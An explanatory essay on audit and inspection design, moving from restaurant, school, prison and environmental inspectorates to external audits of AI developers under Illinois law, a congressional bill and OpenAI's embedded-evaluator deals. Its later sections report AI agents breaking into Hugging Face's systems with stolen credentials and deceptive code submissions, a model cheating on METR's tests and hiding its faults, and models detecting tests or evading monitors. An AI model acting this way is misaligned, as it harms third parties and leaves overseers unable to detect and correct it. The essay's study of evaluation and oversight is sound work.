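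Letting auditees decide whether to display their grades is a weak substitute for requiring it. Maricopa County, Arizona, began giving restaurants this choice in 2011, and *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of inspections there led to a grade online. Restaurants with poor results tended to opt out, but so did some of the very best, perhaps because they felt no need to prove themselves. Diners therefore couldn't assume that a missing grade meant a poor result.

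### Audits that voters read before an election

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and sending auditors to check how they had spent federal money. It published the reports and passed them to the media. By chance, some municipalities were audited before the October 2004 local elections and others afterwards.

Ferraz and Finan's *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008) uses this timing in a sample of 373 municipalities. Suppose auditors found two corrupt contracts in each of two towns, but published one report in July and the other in December. The mayors behaved equally badly, but only the voters in the first town knew on election day. In the 2007 version, Ferraz and Finan estimated that the audits cut mayors' chances of re-election by about 20%, and by more where a local radio station could spread the news.

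A report published two months after the vote would have been just as accurate, but voters could not have acted on it for four years. Parents face the same problem when a school report comes out just after they have had to choose a school. When people need findings for a particular decision, an inspectorate should therefore schedule publication by counting back from the date of that decision.

Brazil's audit lottery sometimes drew the same municipality more than once. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) used these repeat audits to test whether an audit had a lasting effect. They found 8% less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those being audited for the first time. According to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, a summary from the Brazilian university IDP, the data covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities,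 so only about 290 were repeats.

A past audit also made later legal action, such as a prosecution, 20% more likely. In Avis and colleagues' model of how politicians weigh these risks, most of the fall in corruption came from fear of consequences other than losing an election. This result depends on the model, because mayors were not chosen for prosecution by lottery. It still suggests that publishing the reports would have achieved less if prosecutors had ignored them.

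The audits did less to change the officials who work under the mayor, such as the clerks who handle contracts, whom voters cannot remove as they can a mayor. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found a short-run improvement, lasting four years, only in management practices and only in highly corrupt municipalities.

Puerto Rico provides a longer record. Its comptroller audits every municipality repeatedly, in an order set in advance, so the calendar determines which reports appear shortly before an election. In *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (2016), Gustavo Bobonis, Luis Cámara Fuertes and Rainer Schwabe found considerably less corruption where an audit was due in time for voters to use it. Mayors there were also more likely to win re-election. But the next round of audits found no less corruption in those municipalities than in others.

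Their explanation is that the mayors had behaved well because an audit was coming at a bad time for them, not because they were honest. Voters rewarded them, the next audit fell at a less sensitive moment, and the mayors relaxed. This is window dressing lasting an entire electoral term. An inspectorate therefore can't treat one round of well-timed reports as a permanent cure, and should be wary of giving a good performer a long break from audits.

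### Good reasons to hold something back

Publication can also do harm. A report that describes a broken lock on a laboratory door helps burglars until the lock is fixed, and a detailed account of a production process helps competitors. Neither risk justifies keeping the whole report secret. The inspectorate can publish the seriousness of the finding immediately and the details once the lock is fixed, or on a set date if it still isn't. The PCAOB's 12-month rule on audit firms' quality controls works in a similar way. A named official outside the auditee should approve each redaction, and the published version should mark each one.

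Candour is harder to protect. The Pentonville inspectors learned about bullying because their survey was confidential, and a nurse may not report her own mistake if she will be named publicly. Inspectors can usually remove names and still publish what people told them. This works less well at a small site, where a detail such as working nights can identify someone. The inspectorate may then have to report the problem in general terms and give the evidence only to someone who can check it.

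Auditees may also improve the grade instead of the service. Ho and colleagues cite research on report cards for American heart surgeons, which concluded that the cards left patients worse off overall because of how hospitals chose whom to treat. A surgeon who refuses the sickest patients will have a better survival rate. Ho and colleagues also cite Ho's study of New York's restaurant grades, in which inspectors differed so much that the grades were unreliable, and the grading system took inspectors' time away from other enforcement. A grade exaggerates small differences between inspectors, because one point can separate an A from a B.

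### The end of single-word school grades in England

The harm can fall on one person. In November 2022 Ofsted inspected Caversham Primary School in Reading for the first time in 13 years. The school had been rated "outstanding" since 2009 and had gone uninspected under the exemption described earlier. Inspectors judged most areas "good" but found serious weaknesses in how the school kept children safe. Under Ofsted's rules, those weaknesses made the school "inadequate" overall.

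The head teacher, Ruth Perry, took her own life in January 2023, before Ofsted published the report. That December, a coroner concluded that the inspection had contributed to her death. The coroner's concerns included the weeks Perry spent waiting for publication, when rules limited whom she could tell, and a grading system that gave the same grade to a school with a fixable safeguarding problem as to one failing at everything. Ofsted inspected the school again in the summer of 2023 and graded it "good".

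The law required the government to order any council-run school graded "inadequate" to become an academy, which meant a change of control. Parents, local newspapers and estate agents also used the overall grade. Its advantage was that it was easy to understand, but a parent who read only the grade would not have learned that the teaching at Caversham was good.

In September 2024 the government abolished the overall grade for state schools. Since November 2025 Ofsted has issued report cards instead. Each school gets a grade in each of six areas, such as inclusion, achievement, and attendance and behaviour, on a scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional". Inspectors judge safeguarding separately, as either met or not met.

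The cards tell parents more, and a single weakness no longer hides a school's other results. They also give inspectors more chances to be wrong. If inspectors give the wrong grade one time in ten in each area, and the mistakes are unrelated, 47% of schools will receive at least one wrong grade. Each mistake should matter less than a wrong overall grade would, unless the government or the press again reduces the card to a single verdict.

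The change has probably not made inspection less stressful. Before the launch, Ofsted commissioned an assessment from Sinéad Mc Brearty, who runs a charity for teachers' wellbeing, and she concluded that the new system did not reduce the pressure on school leaders. Much of that pressure comes from the consequences of a bad result, so the design of the card cannot remove it. Ofsted could address the coroner's concerns more directly by shortening the wait between verdict and publication, letting school leaders talk to colleagues, and returning quickly where the fault is easy to fix. None of these measures requires it to publish less.

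### From a finding to a repair

Diners can walk past a restaurant with a C in the window, but prisoners can't choose another prison. Where the people at risk have no such choice, publication helps them only if somebody has to respond. Suppose an audit finds that the backup pumps fail at two of a water company's eight pumping stations. A follow-up procedure could run like this:

1. Within seven days, the auditor writes to a named person who controls the money and staff needed for the repair, here the company's chief executive.
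2. The chief executive has 28 days to reply in public. For each finding, the reply accepts it and gives a completion date, or rejects it and gives reasons.
3. After that date, the auditor tests the pumps at both stations, and at one or two of the other six in case the company repaired only what the report mentioned.
4. If the pumps still fail, or the reply never comes, the auditor refers the case to the regulator, which must say publicly what it will do.

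Only the auditor should be able to mark a finding as closed. The chief executive has an interest in closing it early, and could easily record it as done when, for example, new pumps have only been ordered.

Re-checks take few field days. The hypothetical inspectorate with 3,600 field days makes 180 full inspections a year. If a third of them lead to a re-check lasting three staff-days, the re-checks take 180 days, enough for nine full inspections. Giving up 5% of its inspections is worthwhile because the re-checks show whether the others led to any changes.

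The National Audit Office's comparison of five inspectorates in early 2015 shows how much of such a procedure real inspectorates had.

| What they inspect | Sight of the auditee's plan | Tracking progress | Re-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crown Prosecution Service | Within three months, with a chance to comment | Full access to the service's management data | Short published inspection within two years |
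| Police | Copies of the replies sent to the Home Office | Spreadsheet of national recommendations and quarterly meetings | Yearly assessment of every force |
| Youth offending teams (probation inspectorate) | Reviews and approves the plan | Quarterly meetings with the national board | Next full inspection, within a year if results were poor |
| Prisons | Within six months of the inspection | Quarterly monitoring | Next full inspection |
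| Borders and immigration | 24 hours before publication | Brief, irregular summaries from the Home Office | Next full inspection |

The borders inspectorate tried one-day spot checks for a year and then stopped. The prison inspectorate ended its short follow-up visits in April 2013. At both, years could pass before anyone looked at an unresolved problem again.

The prosecution inspectorate, which had the most complete procedure, published a joint report in March 2013 on how police and prosecutors handled hate crimes against disabled people. It was dissatisfied with the response and made a monitoring visit. In July 2014 it told the Crown Prosecution Service privately that much still needed to improve, and that it would inspect again that year and publish the result. The service then rewrote its action plan, and its chief executive sent a message to all staff. The threat of a published re-inspection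 produced a prompt response, although the inspectorate chose this example itself and a new plan does not show that prosecutions improved.

Follow-up also depends on how many recommendations an inspectorate makes. The five inspectorates made about 13,300 in two years, 92% of them in reports on individual prisons and other places of detention, which averaged 65 recommendations each. Government departments told the National Audit Office that they struggled with the volume, and the audit committees of the two main departments did not know how officials prioritised recommendations. By contrast, the 2025 Pentonville report raised 13 concerns, few enough for a governor to work through and an outsider to keep track of.

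Some recommendations had nobody to receive them. The prison inspectorate addressed more than 80% of its recommendations to the governor, who can retrain reception staff but can't reduce the number of people the courts send to prison. Inspectorates said there was no obvious way to get recommendations affecting a whole system carried out. Joint inspections had the same problem because it was unclear who should track their results.

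### Urgent Notifications

The process used at Pentonville in 2025 was designed to refer the worst cases to someone with more power than a prison governor. The Ministry of Justice and the prison inspectorate agreed on it in November 2017, and it gives the chief inspector seven days after an inspection to send the letter. Since 2019 the inspectorate has also made short return visits to selected prisons and published its findings, restoring the kind of re-check it dropped in 2013.

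The process can lead to drastic action. When the inspectorate issued an Urgent Notification for Birmingham prison in August 2018, the government took over the prison from G4S, the private company contracted to run it. Most prisons are publicly run, so the government has no contractor to replace and can only change its own managers, budget or use of the building.

A quick public reply also does not ensure that improvement will last. Exeter prison received Urgent Notifications in May 2018 and November 2022. Bedford received its first in September 2018 and its second in November 2023. In the more than four years between notifications, each prison could have improved and declined again, or its plan could have failed slowly. The inspectorate can tell which happened only if its return visits continue after the first year.

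The inspectorate also has nobody above the justice secretary to write to, although Parliament can ask questions. If the cause is overcrowding, the minister who must answer the letter belongs to the government that decides how many prison places to build and how long sentences should be. This kind of procedure works best on faults that a minister can correct within months, such as a shortage of experienced managers at one prison.

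### Recommendations on publishing inspection data

In *Environmental Inspections in England* (2025), the Office for Environmental Protection, England's environmental watchdog, made recommendations about inspection after looking at 197 environmental laws and studying ten inspection systems in detail, from bathing water to fish farms. Most of the laws do not require any inspections, so regulators decide for themselves how many to make. Their published policies gave few details of how they decided, and it was often hard to tell from public registers which inspections had taken place. The watchdog thought outsiders might suspect that some "risk-based" programmes simply reflected a shortage of money. It also thought regulators had published too little to show whether this was true.

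Without such records, nobody outside could have examined a figure like the Environment Agency's 97% compliance rate in detail. Three of the watchdog's eight recommendations therefore asked regulators to publish details of their inspections, a clear policy on how they check compliance, and what inspections cost.

The government had to reply within three months of the report. It did so through the environment department, Defra, in December 2025.

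| Recommendation | What Defra's *Government response to the OEP review* (2025) promises |
|---|---|
| Publish details of inspections regularly on accessible registers | Work "is underway" on live monitoring data, and water companies will stop monitoring themselves |
| Publish a full policy on compliance checks | The department will review current practice and "agree next steps in Spring 2026" |
| Publish what inspections cost | It will consider what can be done, since staff divide their time between tasks |
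| Review each inspection system periodically and publish the results | It will consider how to strengthen oversight |
| Research how inspections affect environmental performance | It supports this, and describes projects that apply AI to inspection |

The tone is friendly, but little in the table would allow anyone to say later that the department had failed. Live monitoring data is welcome, but it comes from instruments and would not show which sites officers had visited or what they found. The only date given is for agreeing next steps. Projects that use AI to plan or assist inspections may save time, but they are not research into whether inspections reduce pollution. Defra was more definite about a recommendation outside the table, which concerned the official reviews of how environmental laws have worked. It said it would change its guidance to prompt officials to evaluate inspections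 in those reviews.

Part of the weakness was in the recommendations. The watchdog addressed all three on publishing data to "environmental regulators" as a group, which includes national agencies and hundreds of local councils, and set no deadlines. Defra answered on the regulators' behalf. The watchdog could instead have asked the Environment Agency's chief executive to publish, by a fixed date, the site, date, type and result of every inspection in the previous year. Anyone could then have checked the register on that date to see whether the agency had done so.

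## What AI developers are now required or have agreed to accept

At the end of 2026, no American state required developers of the most capable AI models to undergo safety audits. Illinois will be the first to require them, starting in January 2028. Until then, an outsider can examine such a company only on terms the company accepts, and those terms limit what the resulting report can establish.

### Yearly audits in Illinois and a proposal in Congress

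Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues summarise it for the law firm Skadden in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audit duty applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by, for example, escaping its developer's control or helping someone make a biological weapon.

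Each year the company must hire an independent auditor with expertise in the safety of these models. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the Act, including by following its own framework. The auditor's report must explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

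The duties to follow a framework and to have an audit both begin on 1 January 2028. An auditor needs some months of conduct to examine, so the first public report may not appear until late 2028 or later.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require audits nationwide. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, an independent auditor would check each large developer's compliance every year. The very largest developers would also have to retain an "independent verification organisation", licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department, to judge whether their precautions are good enough. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

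Companies can choose to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate any model that could pose "systemic", or very large-scale, risks. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than a similar one already assessed, or if they search for a qualified evaluator in good time and find none. Under the second exception, a shortage of evaluators reduces the number of evaluations a company has to arrange.

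| | Illinois, SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: audit | FRONTIER Act: verification | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with audits from 2028 | Bill | Bill | Voluntary code |
| Who is examined | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | The same size of model, revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | The same size of model, revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Signatories whose models could pose systemic risks |
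| How often | Yearly | Yearly | Continuously | For each such model, with exceptions |
| Against what | The Act, including the developer's own framework | The bill's duties, including a framework that meets federal minimum requirements | Whether precautions keep catastrophic risk acceptable | The systemic risks the code covers |
| By whom | An auditor the developer hires | An independent auditor | A licensed organisation the developer retains | Qualified outside evaluators |
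| What the public sees | A redacted report and summary | A redacted report | The summary mentions no publication | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risk |

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with AI auditors, but neither would have required developers to be audited. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers that volunteered, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

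The American thresholds miss laboratories that have no revenue. Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act would require an audit of a laboratory that raises $5 billion from investors and trains a very capable model but sells nothing. The federal official could later raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them.

The penalties also differ. In Illinois, failing to have the audit can cost a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company required to have an audit. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, so an audit 60 days late could cost $60 million. But if the bill passes, it could end the Illinois audits before they begin. It would stop states from setting their own audit rules for catastrophic AI risk, and Rep. Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one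 of its targets.

### Compliance with a framework that may be too weak

An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework doesn't have to decide whether the framework is any good. Suppose a developer promises to restrict any model that can guide a beginner through nine of the ten steps needed to make a dangerous pathogen. The company tests its new model properly, records that it can guide a beginner through eight, and releases it. The auditor correctly reports full compliance, although many biologists might think eight steps are already too many.

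These audits can reward vague promises. Suppose one company promises to review every alert from its monitoring system within 24 hours and misses the deadline for 40 of 10,000 alerts. Another promises only "timely" review and takes a week to review most alerts. The audit report will list a deviation for the first company but may list none for the second. Auditors of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act had the same problem when the platforms largely set their own standards for reducing risk.

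Compliance audits are still useful, because a published promise means little if nobody checks it. Illinois also requires developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly. If the company in the example raised its limit from nine steps to ten, outsiders would see the change and could object.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the new federal official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, so the compliance auditor could check a company against more than its own promises. The verification organisation would then judge whether the company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

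This second test would be hard to apply. Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion of benefits, but its misuse could cause $1 trillion of harm. If the chance of that harm is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but if the chance is 30%, the expected loss is $300 billion and it fails. There is no record of such disasters from which to calculate the chance, so two honest and competent organisations could reach opposite conclusions. A company that can choose between them has a reason to prefer the more optimistic one.

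Evidently to address this danger, the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how independent these organisations were of the AI industry. But the developer would still hire its own verifier, much as the Gujarat plants hired their own auditors before the experiment.

The bill provides for a stronger response to a bad finding. A verification organisation that identified an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use, initially for up to 45 days. The developer could challenge the order at an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it. By contrast, Illinois auditors can only describe a problem and recommend a repair, and any penalty depends on the attorney general bringing a case.

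### Promises made in September 2026

While these laws were being debated or waiting to take effect, several companies made their own promises. Six of them signed the White House accord on 29 September, which covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. OpenAI described its part as agreeing to "independent assessments of our safety controls", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

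Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a company and have continuing access to its staff and systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Anthropic's pledge as "employee-level access". This is a much larger commitment than hiring an external auditor, who might see only selected documents.

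Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later published a second essay on slowing the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that the essay listed five things Amodei thought AI legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had already taken on its own.

The case for embedding evaluators rests partly on an incident in July 2026. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Outside evaluators had usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development.

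Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gives two further reasons. The first is that a company's procedures matter as much as the model, for example whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. The second is that models can detect when they are being tested. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that this awareness changes how models behave. A release test can therefore make a model look better than it is, even when the company has done nothing to prepare for the test.

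Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it offers embedded evaluations. But the Hugging Face incident is good evidence for the narrower claim that a check just before release comes too late for some dangers.

### The four OpenAI agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Most of the work concerns alignment, or whether a model does what its developers intend.

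| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, with OpenAI able to request redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Undesired behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, with a second assessment of its monitoring planned | Its findings, according to OpenAI |
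| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and other faults | A report on released models only, subject to redactions |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help find faults during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions. A badly designed reward can teach the model to cheat, so evaluators want to see this stage and the model's reasoning during it.

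Apollo is sending six researchers to OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, they can examine relevant code, data, rewards and reasoning, and question intermediate versions of a model, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

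The rules on talking to employees are stricter. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from system logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. Readers then learn that some evidence is missing, but not whether it concerned a brief fault or a serious failure.

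The most detailed public terms appear in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

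Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious limit because the main model in the Hugging Face incident was internal. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, it could tell the board committee but not the public. The committee may well act on the warning, but outsiders would have to trust that it had.

Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy than to audit. Its researchers will help OpenAI find and fix faults during training, which may make the models safer. Outsiders should still give its published findings less weight as an independent check, because Goodfire is examining work it is also helping to improve. It does appear willing to turn down OpenAI's money. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

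OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, September 2026). A delay makes sense for a security hole, which others could exploit before it is fixed, but it makes less sense for a finding that staff ignored alerts.

### The argument over "employee-like" access

Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

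OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. This is a reasonable defence of starting small, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the White House accord but fall short of Altman's pledge.

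METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had published its own proposal for such an assessment in October, asking for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's actual assignment would be "less expansive", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine is not a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the quoted words come from OpenAI itself.

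In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised and was limiting the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Both accounts appear in Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch.

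Both accounts may be partly true, since the run could be OpenAI's largest and still be only part of what Apollo needs. Neither side has identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell how much the company is restricting the work.

Two of the four claims that Apollo is supposed to test show why the audit's scope matters. One claim is that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control. Apollo could disprove it by finding a reward that encouraged subversion in a single training run, but finding none in that run wouldn't rule out a problem in another. Another claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and testing it requires records from after training. Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. That would be disappointing, but more useful than a reassuring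 conclusion based on too little evidence.

### What METR could establish on three sets of terms

METR had worked with AI companies on three different sets of terms earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whole companies. Each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. It needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public information.

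This was valuable because METR saw models that nobody outside the companies could use. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, so later rounds could show whether monitoring is improving. But readers can't tell how much relevant evidence the companies held back, and a company with bad news can decline to take part. Outsiders should pay attention if a participant in the pilot stays out of the next round.

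The second report evaluated one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had access to the model, its reasoning, and information from OpenAI under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

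METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured time horizon therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating.

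| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR considered none of these figures reliable. It had good evidence that the model cheated, because its researchers saw this in their own tests. Its conclusion that the model could not fully automate AI research was less independent, because it relied on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the general trend in AI progress.

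METR also found some reassurance in the misbehaviour that OpenAI had disclosed. OpenAI's monitoring had detected the model hiding its own faults, which suggested that the monitoring would also detect something worse. This inference is weaker than it may appear, because the number of incidents detected does not show how many were missed. METR also worries that a later model with fewer visible faults may have learned to evade detection.

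Testing the monitoring system directly would provide better evidence. An assessor could stage 50 violations and count how many the monitors caught. OpenAI says METR recently stress-tested the company's monitors, and the two have tentatively agreed on another test.

For the third report, METR worked on OpenAI's premises to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The team was made up of two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. In its August 2026 report, METR counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

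Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours between them, or about seven seconds for each message or file. The investigators therefore delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and the AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. For most of the analysis, METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack.

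The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Critics complained that the investigation covered only one week in July and a fixed list of seven questions, and that OpenAI could redact the report.

Even so, the logs were strong evidence of what the agents had done and what reasons they had written down. Without the investigation, the public would have had only OpenAI's own account. The investigation could not show whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or why training had produced agents that behaved this way. To answer those questions, the investigators would have needed to examine other incidents and run experiments on the model.

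### Who the evaluators are and who pays for their work

All these checks rely on a small number of specialist organisations. Apollo's assessment, with six people working for four months, amounts to 24 person-months. Repeating it once a year for all six companies that signed the White House accord would take 144 person-months, or 18 specialists if each can spend eight months a year on assessments. They would examine only whether models secretly work against their developers. The companies would need other experts to examine biological risks, hacking and the security of their buildings and computers.

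Eighteen people would be a small staff for a prison inspectorate. It is hard to find people who understand how a frontier model is trained and don't already work for a company that trains one. A developer could also reduce the supply of such people by acquiring an evaluator, as the reported attempt to buy Goodfire shows. OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. The cooling-off periods could help if they stop evaluators from moving straight into jobs at the company they have just examined.

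Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI provides the computers, workspace and computing power. METR relies mainly on donations and has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to models. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR used an estimated $400,000 worth of AI analysis at OpenAI's expense.

Refusing a fee removes one source of pressure, but the evaluator still needs the company's permission to do its work. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. An evaluator in this position might hesitate to write a harsh report if it hoped for better access later. Nothing suggests that Transluce has done so, and its promise to publish refused requests would make it awkward for OpenAI to punish a critical report. The FRONTIER Act would address the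 problem more directly by giving verification organisations a legal right to access unredacted records at any time.

Free access can also be too short to be useful. Some outside reviewers of AI models have had more than 20 working days before release, others have had less than a week, and some have had no access until after release. Only the company can give reviewers more time with an unreleased model, even if a donor pays for more researchers.

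OpenAI's description of its earlier work with outsiders helps explain why the new agreements were controversial. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presented third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or provide additional evidence for them. The company chooses which claims to put forward under such an arrangement. Apollo is still assigned four agreed claims, but METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, so it has a better chance of finding a problem that nobody at OpenAI thought to ask about.

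### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He also alleged that OpenAI's internal culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability.

These are allegations, and the count of 80 may include minor incidents. If the number is right, METR's on-site investigation covered only one of the 80 incidents. The lawsuit could bring out evidence about the others, because a court can order a company to hand over documents and make its staff testify under oath. The four assessors can do neither. But a lawsuit can take years and concerns what has already gone wrong, whereas Apollo and METR may be able to warn OpenAI about a model before its release.

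## Planning an audit programme for AI developers

OSHA would need about 185 years to visit every workplace it oversees once, but a modest team could visit every frontier developer each year. Auditors would therefore have little need to choose between developers, but they would have to choose what to examine at each one, because a developer may have dozens of models in use or in training and make many safety claims about them.

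### What carries over from other inspectorates

Much of what inspectorates have learned applies to choosing which models to audit. Suppose a developer has 40 versions of its models, and an auditor examines the six that the public can use and finds that all six have good safeguards. Calling the company safe on this evidence would repeat the Environment Agency's mistake of counting uninspected sites as compliant. Brundage and colleagues call this error "portfolio blindness" and point out that the other versions may include internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. As with waste sites, the auditor should list every version, then examine the riskiest and a few others chosen at random.

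The list itself is harder to obtain, because only the developer knows everything it is training. The Environment Agency knows where its sites are because it issues the permits. Auditors can check the developer's list against its computer use. If its chips ran for 100 million hours in a year and the listed work accounts for 92 million, the developer has to explain the other eight million. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting and say it is still technically difficult.

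AI systems also change much faster than prisons. A developer can change a system's behaviour in an afternoon by loosening a filter or connecting the model to a new tool, without releasing a new model.

There is also no agreed standard for what is safe enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. An auditor who holds each company to its own framework could be applying 12 different standards. Until there is a common standard, auditors should publish their criteria before they start, and report what they measured as well as whether they thought it adequate. For example, a finding that staff reviewed 60% of serious alerts within a day will still be useful if a later standard requires 90%.

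Models can also detect tests, a difficulty that Apollo Research raised and that Bengio and colleagues report has become more common. Surprise visits don't solve this, because a model may recognise a test from its wording. Records of ordinary use are better evidence, and AI developers can keep far more of them than most auditees, such as prisons. A company's servers can store what a model wrote, which alerts it set off and who responded, so inspectors can review what happened months earlier.

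### How quickly a yearly audit goes out of date

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of the models METR has reviewed, which gives a rough minimum for how often one company's models change. The table uses a hypothetical auditor who completed yearly audits of OpenAI on 31 January 2025 and 31 January 2026.

| OpenAI models | Date of METR's review | Age of the latest yearly audit |
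|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 75 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 188 days |
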